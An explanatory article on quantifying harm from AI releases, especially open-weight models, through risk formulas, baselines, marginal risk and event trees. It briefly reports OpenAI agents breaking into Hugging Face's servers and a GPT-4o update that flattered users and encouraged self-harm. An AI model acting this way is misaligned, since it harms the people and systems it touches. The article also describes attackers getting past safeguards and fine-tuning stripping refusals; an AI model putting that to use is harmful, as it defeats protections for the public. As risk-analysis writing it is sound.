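# Estimating the probability that a released AI capability leads to harm, including open-weight release

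## What is being estimated, and what release changes

Estimating the probability that a released AI capability leads to harm is a problem in risk analysis, which engineers use to quantify rare, serious failures. An AI developer that finds its model can do something dangerous, such as help break into computer networks, has to decide who may use it. The estimator tries to work out how likely serious harm is if the developer releases the model. This is hardest for open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

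Developers mostly measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set capability thresholds, attach protective measures to each one and test new models against them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these thresholds cover only capability, which is a source of risk and not the risk itself. A test score doesn't show who would use the capability, against whom, or how often an attempt would succeed. Aviation regulators in the United States, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want AI decisions to rest on similar claims, for example that if a model scores above a certain mark on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed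 $1 billion a year.

### From hazard to expected harm

Estimators have to distinguish several terms that are often confused in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A capability is something a model can do, and a dangerous capability is one kind of hazard. Misuse is a person's use of a capability for a harmful end. Harm is the resulting damage, which analysts measure in deaths, injuries or money. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. For example, a model's ability to write convincing begging letters in a stranger's name is a capability. A swindler who sends a thousand of these letters is misusing it, and harm occurs once a recipient sends money.

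Some harm is unintentional. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes users who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) for innocent purposes and accidentally weaken its safety behaviour.

To calculate risk, Murray and colleagues multiply three terms:

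*risk = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

An attempt here is whatever starts the chain of events. The result is the expected harm per year, which is the average harm if the same year could be repeated many times. The full method splits the first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year.

The middle term usually covers several steps. Each step has a conditional probability, written P(B | A), which is the probability that step B happens given that the previous step, A, has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year to shut down a company's network for ransom, for a total of 200 attempts. One attempt in ten gets in, so P(entry) is 0.1. One in five of those shuts the network down, so P(shutdown | entry) is 0.2. The probability that an attempt succeeds is therefore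 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which makes four shutdowns a year. At $500,000 each, the expected harm is $2 million a year. An analyst who mistook the 0.2 for the probability that an attempt succeeds would overstate the harm tenfold.

If a new model raises the chance of entry from 0.1 to 0.15, shutdowns rise to six a year and expected harm rises to $3 million. The extra $1 million is the marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. If the model also draws in 50 groups that previously lacked the skill, attempts rise to 400, shutdowns to 12 and expected harm to $6 million. A capability test might have predicted the higher chance of entry, but it could not have predicted the increase in attempts, which depends on how many people want to try.

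The same expected harm can also come from very different probabilities of harm. An expected loss of $2 million a year might come from four ordinary shutdowns a year or from a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $2 billion disaster. In the second case, nearly every year passes without a disaster, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the danger is small.

Murray and colleagues cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts one step earlier in the chain and leaves out the size of the harm: P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse). The formula is easy to remember but coarse, since "harm given misuse" may contain a dozen steps with quite different probabilities. Estimators therefore usually break the chain into an event tree, a diagram with a probability on each branch.

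### Forms of release and the controls they leave

A developer can choose how widely to make a model available. It may use the model only internally. It may give access to a few chosen customers. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work. A developer may also run the model as a public online service, through a website or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests), or it may publish the weights. The table shows what the developer can still do in each case.

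| Form of release | Refuse requests | Watch use | Ban users | Patch the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public online service | Yes | Yes, across a large and varied public | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Open weights | Only through training that holders can undo | No | No | Only for holders who choose to update | No |

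CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the use of these controls in an online service. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because the model ran on a system it oversaw.

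Controls on closed models can still fail. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. Setting the chance of misuse of a monitored service at zero therefore exaggerates the risk that open release adds.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the provider's controls at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, describes the options to detect misuse, control access and withdraw a model as "lost permanently". Responsibility passes to whoever runs the copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint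 guidance that businesses may have to supply controls a provider would otherwise have handled. Attackers have no reason to supply these controls, though careful firms will.

Some developers put a model online before releasing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro online in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Waiting is valuable partly because outsiders can test the model while the developer can still change its plans. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used the interval before the release of an earlier Moonshot model's weights to examine that model, Kimi K3, for hacking ability in July 2026. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

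### Why publication is final

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluations showed that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way because it had published the weights. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

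Taking down the official copy of a released model achieves little. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Licences are also a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

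A model's safeguards are no longer dependable once other people hold its weights. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, which a holder can choose not to run. Refusals come from training, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make removing them burdensome. Not every attacker has to do that work, because anyone who has removed a model's safeguards can share the modified copy. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models that no longer refuse requests. An estimator should probably assume that such a copy of any popular model will exist.

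Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because someone with the weights then has to add knowledge that the model never had. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it failed on gpt-oss. Hacking may be a harder case, since the skills of attack and defence overlap heavily. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. By the company's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model still solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions.

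Publication can therefore change every term of the risk equation. Attempts may increase because nobody can ban a user, more of them may succeed because the model no longer refuses, and harm may continue for longer because nobody can switch the model off. Hardware requirements counteract these effects. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more specialised chips. Because of such requirements, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Cloud companies weaken this constraint, however, because they can rent out access to an open model independently of its developer.

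Releasing a model's weights also leaves the estimator with less evidence. A company that runs its own service can count suspicious requests and banned accounts, but once the weights are published the developer has no such count, and information comes only in scattered outside reports. In October 2026, for example, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, who relay the finding, give no total for attempts that failed or went unnoticed.

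### What openness gives in return

The estimate should also count the benefits of open weights, some of which reduce risk. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the leading edge. Open weights also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, guardrails on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering, so it used open models to investigate.

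Competition is another benefit. Running a model that performs as well as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago and about $0.40 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The figures come from Mozilla, which credits open models with much of the fall. Mozilla advocates for open models, so its account of the cause deserves some caution.

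People disagree about whether open-weight release adds more harm than it prevents. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' own. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls the belief that open models are inherently dangerous misguided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Neither side estimates how much harm a given release would add or prevent. Casper and colleagues say the additional risk of open models over closed ones is unclear.

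### Who needs the estimates

Developers need these estimates first, because they decide what to release. Government safety institutes need them to turn test results into advice, and regulators have begun to need them too. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, treats four dangers as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. Signatories commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025). According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a developer using this framework compares its risk assessment with tiers of systemic risk before going ahead with development, release or use. For open models, Özcan and colleagues explain, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation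 and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring after release is so difficult.

By late 2026, leading open models trailed closed ones by months (four to seven in cyber ability, by AISI's measurements), and the largest publishers of open weights had grown more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba unveiled its newest Qwen model without releasing the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Safety testing was still limited. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

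In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into three levels for each area of risk. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open models after standard checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models but falls short of the best closed ones requires a further assessment and an ethics committee's approval. If a model matches the best closed models in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must establish a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights, and it judges access through its own website and API separately. The levels rank a model's capability against its rivals, which gives DeepSeek a reason to examine strong models more closely but doesn't estimate how likely harm would be if it published the weights.

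## Choosing the harm, the period and the comparison

The probability of harm is undefined until the estimator specifies the harmful event, the period in which it could happen and the scenario to compare against. Without these details, two experts who answer 1% and 30% may not disagree, since one may be thinking of an engineered pandemic next year and the other of any large fraud before 2040.

### Making the question precise

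Suppose a developer wants to know whether releasing its model is dangerous. An estimator can tighten the question one line at a time:

1. How likely is it that releasing the model will lead to serious harm?
2. How likely is a biological attack that kills at least 100,000 people?
3. How likely is such an attack in the twelve months after the release?
4. How much more likely is such an attack in those twelve months if the developer publishes the weights than if it offers the model only as a monitored online service?

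Line 2 names an event and gives it a threshold. A high threshold focuses the estimate on the disasters that governments most want to prevent, but leaves almost no past cases to learn from. For cyberattacks, the threshold may be a sum of money, and the estimator has to specify whether it applies to one incident or to a year's total. A thousand frauds of $1 million each in one year would meet a $1 billion threshold for the year's total, but not one for a single incident.

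Line 3 sets the period. If the annual probability is 1% and stays constant, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Published weights remain available indefinitely, so the estimator has to choose an end date and state it.

Line 4 adds the comparison, which turns the answer into a marginal risk. It also removes the words "lead to", because the estimator compares the total risk in two worlds and doesn't have to trace any particular attack back to the model. An attack that uses the model but would have succeeded just as well without it happens in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the difference, although a tally of AI-assisted attacks would include it. The answer should be in percentage points, because a rise of one percentage point from 1% to 2% is also a doubling, and readers will react differently to the two descriptions.

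### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making this comparison. They adapted them from threat modelling, the method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their own examples is the use of open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent:

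1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the offenders are mostly individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
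3. Describe the defences that exist already. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people without any expertise can use it. Several real incidents had already occurred.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. The generators run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but platforms can still act against models tailored for abuse.
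6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, models already in circulation will remain open to misuse even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. They came to the opposite conclusion about using open models to find weaknesses in software, because attackers already had automated tools for that, there was no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. Both cases involve weights that nobody can recall, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much risk a release adds.

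Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six. The study of fraudulent emails described the threat clearly but didn't examine whether the messages would get past email services' built-in filters. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues thought the cost of distributing it, for instance by maintaining fake accounts, was likely to matter more. The study of biological risk made no comparison with information already on the internet.

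Kapoor and colleagues stress that such gaps don't make a study wrong, but a study with these gaps can't show on its own that open models increased the risk. The gaps aren't evidence that the increase was small, either. Tse and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

The conclusion about software weaknesses is probably out of date. It was based on the assumption that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on its findings page *Open-weight models*. According to the report, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The fifth step is in dispute too. Clem Delangue, chief executive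 of Hugging Face, which used an open model to defend itself in July, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its final ratings are also words such as "low" and "considerable", so to get a number, an estimator has to work through the chain of probabilities twice, once with the release and once without it.

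### Four baselines for the same release

The analyst has to choose the second of those worlds. The table uses invented figures for one new open model. When attackers use the model, 8% of their attempts at a particular attack succeed.

| What the attacker would use instead | Success without the release | Success with the release | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only skill and reference books | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
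| Web search | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| The best existing open model | 7.5% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

Someone who wants to show that the model is dangerous can cite the 6 points, and its developer can cite the 0.5. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. A comparison with a world without AI measures how much AI as a whole has contributed, which matters to a government planning its defences. Web search is the natural baseline for an experiment in which one group gets a model and the other gets only the internet. A comparison with existing open models measures what one more release adds to the models attackers can already download.

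The comparison with a closed model is the hardest to interpret because its result depends on what else attackers can use. It appears to match the choice developers often face, between publishing the weights and running the model as a service. In the table, an attacker refused by the service could switch to the existing open model and succeed 7.5% of the time, so publishing the weights would add 0.5 points rather than the 2 points in the last row. If no comparable open model existed, the attacker's next best option would be web search, the safeguards would matter much more, and the 2-point difference would be correct. For a release decision, the estimator should therefore assume that attackers have every existing alternative and will choose the best one.

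The closed baseline should include both attackers who get past the safeguards and those the provider fails to notice. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, misuse can be hard to recognise. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may be its author or an attacker, and their requests can look the same.

Real releases show the same pattern. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and other open models did about as well. The release seems to have added little compared with those models. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the release could have added a lot compared with what a novice could do without AI.

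Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is a similar example in cybersecurity. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 offered attackers no new ability compared with those closed models, but compared with other open models it gave them the strongest cyber ability yet available without lasting safeguards. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a comparable closed model from Anthropic. The lower price could increase the number of attempts.

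The choice of baseline can affect how carefully a developer checks a model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive scrutiny for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, standard evaluations for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below them. Under that rule, the best open model could receive only a light check if closed models were far ahead. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. DeepSeek's policy addresses the problem more directly by comparing a new model with both open and closed rivals.

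### Ten small increases

Marginal risk has weaknesses even with a sensible baseline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as one way to assess open models, but warns that it is complex to estimate in practice and that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases.

Suppose the annual probability of some disaster is 1%, and each of ten successive releases multiplies it by 1.05. The probability is 1.05% after the first release, 1.10% after the second and about 1.63% after the tenth. Each developer could truthfully say that its release had added less than a tenth of a percentage point, but together the ten releases would have raised the probability by 63%.

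The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, compared this to the story of the boiling frog, which fails to notice its water slowly heating up. It proposed that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before they assess any single increase. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

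The objection is sound, but it applies to a baseline that moves with every release. An estimator can avoid the problem by reporting both the increase over the situation just before the release and the total risk compared with a fixed limit or past date. However, no single developer is responsible for the total. If ten companies each add 5%, none has broken a limit of its own, so a shared limit probably requires a regulator or an agreement among the companies.

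The 63% also assumes that each release adds something new and that defences don't improve. Ten models with nearly the same abilities might add very little after the first. If better defences cut the risk by 5% between one release and the next, they nearly cancel the increase from each release, and after ten rounds the risk is about 2.5% lower than at the start. The 2025 edition also says that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

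### Adding risk or bringing it forward

So far the increases have been permanent. But if somebody else would soon have published an equally capable model, a release only brings the risk forward. For small probabilities, the total effect is approximately:

*added probability = increase per year × years until an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway*

Suppose a release raises the annual probability of a disaster by 0.85 percentage points. If an equally capable open model would otherwise have appeared six months later, the release adds about 0.43 points in total (0.85 × 0.5), because after those six months the risk is the same with or without the release. If no such model would have appeared for five years, the release adds roughly 4 points.

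This calculation can easily understate the risk that a release adds. It assumes that the later model would have been just as useful to attackers, and that the first release doesn't affect what other developers do. Others can build on published weights, so one release may speed up the next. If it also brings each later generation forward by six months, the extra half-year of risk recurs with every generation. An earlier release also gives defenders less time to prepare, which could make the annual increase in risk larger during those extra months.

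The reasoning can also be circular. Two developers might each publish a dangerous model because each expects the other to do so within weeks. Each would be right that its own release added little risk. But if they could agree to wait, neither model would appear, which would prevent much more risk than either developer estimated for its own release.

### Measured lags and waiting times

The formula requires a waiting time. Researchers have measured the lag between open and closed models, which resembles one.

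Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. The lag is six months under a stricter rule, where the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI says these figures may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't release their best closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, adds that standardised tests leave out the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

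Lags in cyber ability are similar or somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder reports that security researchers at Lyptus estimated a lag of about 5.7 months. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model.

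AISI reasonably describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before today's best closed capabilities become available without the same safeguards. But using the lag as the waiting time in the formula is usually a mistake, because the formula requires a forecast of when the next open model of equal ability will arrive, and the lag is measured back from an open model to the closed model it has matched.

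Suppose open models reach any given closed capability after a six-month lag. If a company published the weights of a new model at the closed frontier, other open models would take about six months to catch up. If it published a model that only matched closed models from five months ago, the expected wait would be about one month. Most leading open models are like the second model, because most of the lag has passed by the time they come out.

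Epoch AI's scores show that the wait for a higher-scoring open model can be short. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.5 beat its score 57 days later. GLM-5.1 overtook Kimi K2.5 after another 70 days, and Kimi K2.6 overtook GLM-5.1 after 13 days. At 0.85 points a year, waits of 13 to 70 days add 0.03 to 0.16 points to the probability. The four-month lag would add 0.28 points.

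These waits are approximate, because the scores' margins of error overlap and the index measures general ability. The wait for a specific dangerous capability could be longer. The next open model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking, especially now that Tencent and Moonshot have deliberately limited such abilities. Past waits may also predict the next one poorly. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An estimator should therefore give a range of waiting times for the particular capability and show how the result changes across that range.

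The appropriate wait also depends on who is deciding. A single developer can assume its competitors will keep publishing, so it may need to consider only a few weeks of extra risk. A government considering a rule for all developers can't assume this, because the rule would also hold back the competitors' models. It would count the full 0.85 points for every year that the rule kept such models from appearing.

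## Building the event tree from release to harm

The waiting-time calculation used an assumed annual increase in risk of 0.85 percentage points. To estimate that increase, an analyst first has to lay out the steps from release to harm, usually with an event tree, a fault tree or a Bayesian network.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with one event and branches forward into what could follow. Each complete path is a scenario, and the analyst multiplies the conditional probabilities along it to get its probability. Event trees work best when the starting event is known, such as a burst pipe or a model's release, and the later steps happen in a fairly clear order.

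A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, which the analyst joins with gates. An AND gate means every cause is necessary, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate means any one cause is enough. For example, an attacker might get into a network by deceiving an employee (probability 0.375) or through a flaw in the software (0.2). If the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.625 × 0.8), or 0.5. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one route rules out the other. An attacker who had to choose one of these routes would have at most a 0.375 chance of getting in. Fault trees are most useful when the analyst knows which harm to prevent but not all the ways it could happen.

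Working backwards also helps an organisation divide up a limit on risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The example requires harms without human malice to have a probability below 1 in 20,000, and it allows 1 in 40,000 each for harms from an AI agent's scheming and harms from mistakes. The two allowances can add up to the limit because, for rare events, the probability at an OR gate is almost exactly the sum of the probabilities of its causes.

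A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. It can show how one cause affects several steps, as an attacker's skill does at every stage of an attack, which is hard to show in a tree. The analyst can enter new evidence at any point and recalculate the rest, but has to estimate more probabilities first. Murray and colleagues use a network with small event trees and fault trees inside it, because trees alone are worse at handling shared causes and uncertain inputs. A plain event tree is usually enough for a first estimate, and a reader can check it by hand.

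### From reactor accidents to bioterrorism

Engineers call this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gained prominence in the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called the Rasmussen Report, laid the theoretical foundations for later reactor assessments. Reactors suit the method because engineers can list the parts, study how often each one fails and combine the results.

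The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the method to deliberate attacks. The National Research Council records that DHS completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents with an event tree of 17 stages, from how often a group attempts an attack to whether anyone detects it. The stages included decisions by terrorists and chances for the authorities to intervene. Experts supplied the probabilities. In theory, the tree for a single agent could have 350 million paths.

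DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work, and the Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support. The report's third chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, gives an example of a mathematical mistake. If terrorists who have carried out one attack have a 90% chance of evading capture before each further attack, they will carry out ten attacks on average. DHS's original formula gave 1.25, and its corrected formula gave 91.

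DHS had also scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to one, which hid the total risk. A defence that cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any published result. The committee recommended reporting the actual risk and merging stages that weren't essential.

AI companies have adopted the idea of tracing pathways to harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind works out the most plausible ways people could misuse a model and the damage to expect from each, then uses the results to decide which capabilities to test for.

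### A worked example

Imagine an attack on a computer network that stops a city's trains for more than a day. All the numbers here are invented. The path from release to harm has six stages:

1. Someone obtains the model. With open weights, nearly anyone who wants it can get it.
2. That person or group intends this kind of harm.
3. They attempt it.
4. They clear the technical steps. They get into the network (probability 0.5) and then reach the systems that control the trains (0.3).
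5. They escape detection until they are ready to act (0.2).
6. They cause enough damage to stop the trains for more than a day (0.1).

The first three stages determine the number of attempts. It is usually better to estimate this number by counting the groups that might plausibly try than by multiplying downloads by the share of users who intend harm, because nobody knows that share. A guess of one in 100,000 gives ten times as many attackers as a guess of one in a million. If there are ten groups that might try without the release, and each makes two attempts a year, there are 20 attempts a year.

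Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.003. Twenty attempts a year therefore produce 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. To turn this rate into the probability of at least one success in a year, the analyst uses the formula:

*probability of at least one success = 1 − exp(−rate)*

The term exp(−rate) is the probability of no successes, if successes occur independently and at a steady average rate. A rate of 0.06 gives a 5.8% probability of at least one success. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives the same answer, because the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.997²⁰, or 94.2%. For rare events the rate and the probability are almost equal, but the probability falls further below the rate as the rate rises. At four successes a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 98%.

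Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. Ten more groups decide they are capable of the attack, so attempts double to 40. The model also helps attackers reach the control systems, which raises the second probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The rate rises to 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.24 successes a year, and the annual probability rises to 21.3%. The marginal risk is 15.5 percentage points.

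| What happens to the year's attempts | Without the release | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fail to enter the network | 10 | 20 |
| They enter but can't reach the control systems | 7 | 8 |
| They reach the control systems but defenders detect them | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| They escape detection but cause less than a day's disruption | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| They stop the trains for more than a day | 0.06 | 0.24 |
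| **Total** | **20** | **40** |

By the table's estimates, defenders would catch nearly ten attackers a year at the control systems after the release, up from about two. The analyst can watch for this increase, whereas disasters would probably remain too rare to count. If the number of attackers caught had not risen after a year or two, the analyst would have good reason to revise the tree.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting steps

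Each event tree covers one kind of attack, but a capable model could assist with many. Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI have published rules for choosing among them. They describe each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, they take the actors from a five-level scale that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states, the targets from official lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from a study of real incidents. Together these give 560 combinations.

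They then discard most of the combinations. They keep scenarios that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. Among the rest, they favour scenarios where a language model would make attackers more skilled, let them work on a larger scale or make a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection.

The selection can't give the total risk, and Murray and colleagues don't claim it does. They also acknowledge that it favours familiar attacks, but think this is acceptable because they look only twelve months ahead. That defence is weaker for open-weight models, since attackers will have years to find new uses for them.

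Within each scenario, Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because a model might attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. They then divide the attack itself into steps until an expert can estimate each one and every way that AI could help has a place in the tree. Several further rules keep the tree from growing too large. Applied to the train example, they are:

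- **Leave out steps that the attack doesn't need.** The attackers might like to erase their traces, but the trains will stop whether they do or not.
- **Count each way of failing only once.** If the 0.5 for entering the network already allows for alarms at the entrance, the detection step should cover only later alarms.
- **Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attackers down a different path.** These make the later probabilities hard to define.
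- **Don't split a step when the only data are about the whole.** If records show how often intruders get into such networks, an expert can use them directly. Estimating each method of entry separately would add guesswork.

Smaller steps are easier to think about. They show where a defence would do the most good, and the analyst can link each one to a key risk indicator, such as a score on a relevant test. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. Small errors also multiply. If a step has a true probability of 0.5 and the analyst divides it into five equally likely parts, each part should have a probability of about 0.87. An expert who estimates 0.8 for each part is only slightly wrong about any one of them, but the estimate for the whole step falls to 0.33 instead of 0.5.

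### The three-factor formula

At the other extreme, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply capability, misuse and harm. Their product has no term for the number of attempts, so the result depends on how "misuse" is defined.

Before the release in the train example, the capability exists and someone is almost certain to misuse it, so the first two factors are both about 1. If misuse means a single attempt, the probability of harm is 0.3%. If it means a year's 20 attempts, the probability is 5.8%. The second reading is correct for an annual estimate, but the result then depends almost entirely on the last factor, the probability of harm given misuse. This makes the effect of a release easy to miss. If the release doubles attempts from 20 to 40, the probability of misuse stays at about 1, so an analyst has to remember to raise the probability of harm given misuse instead.

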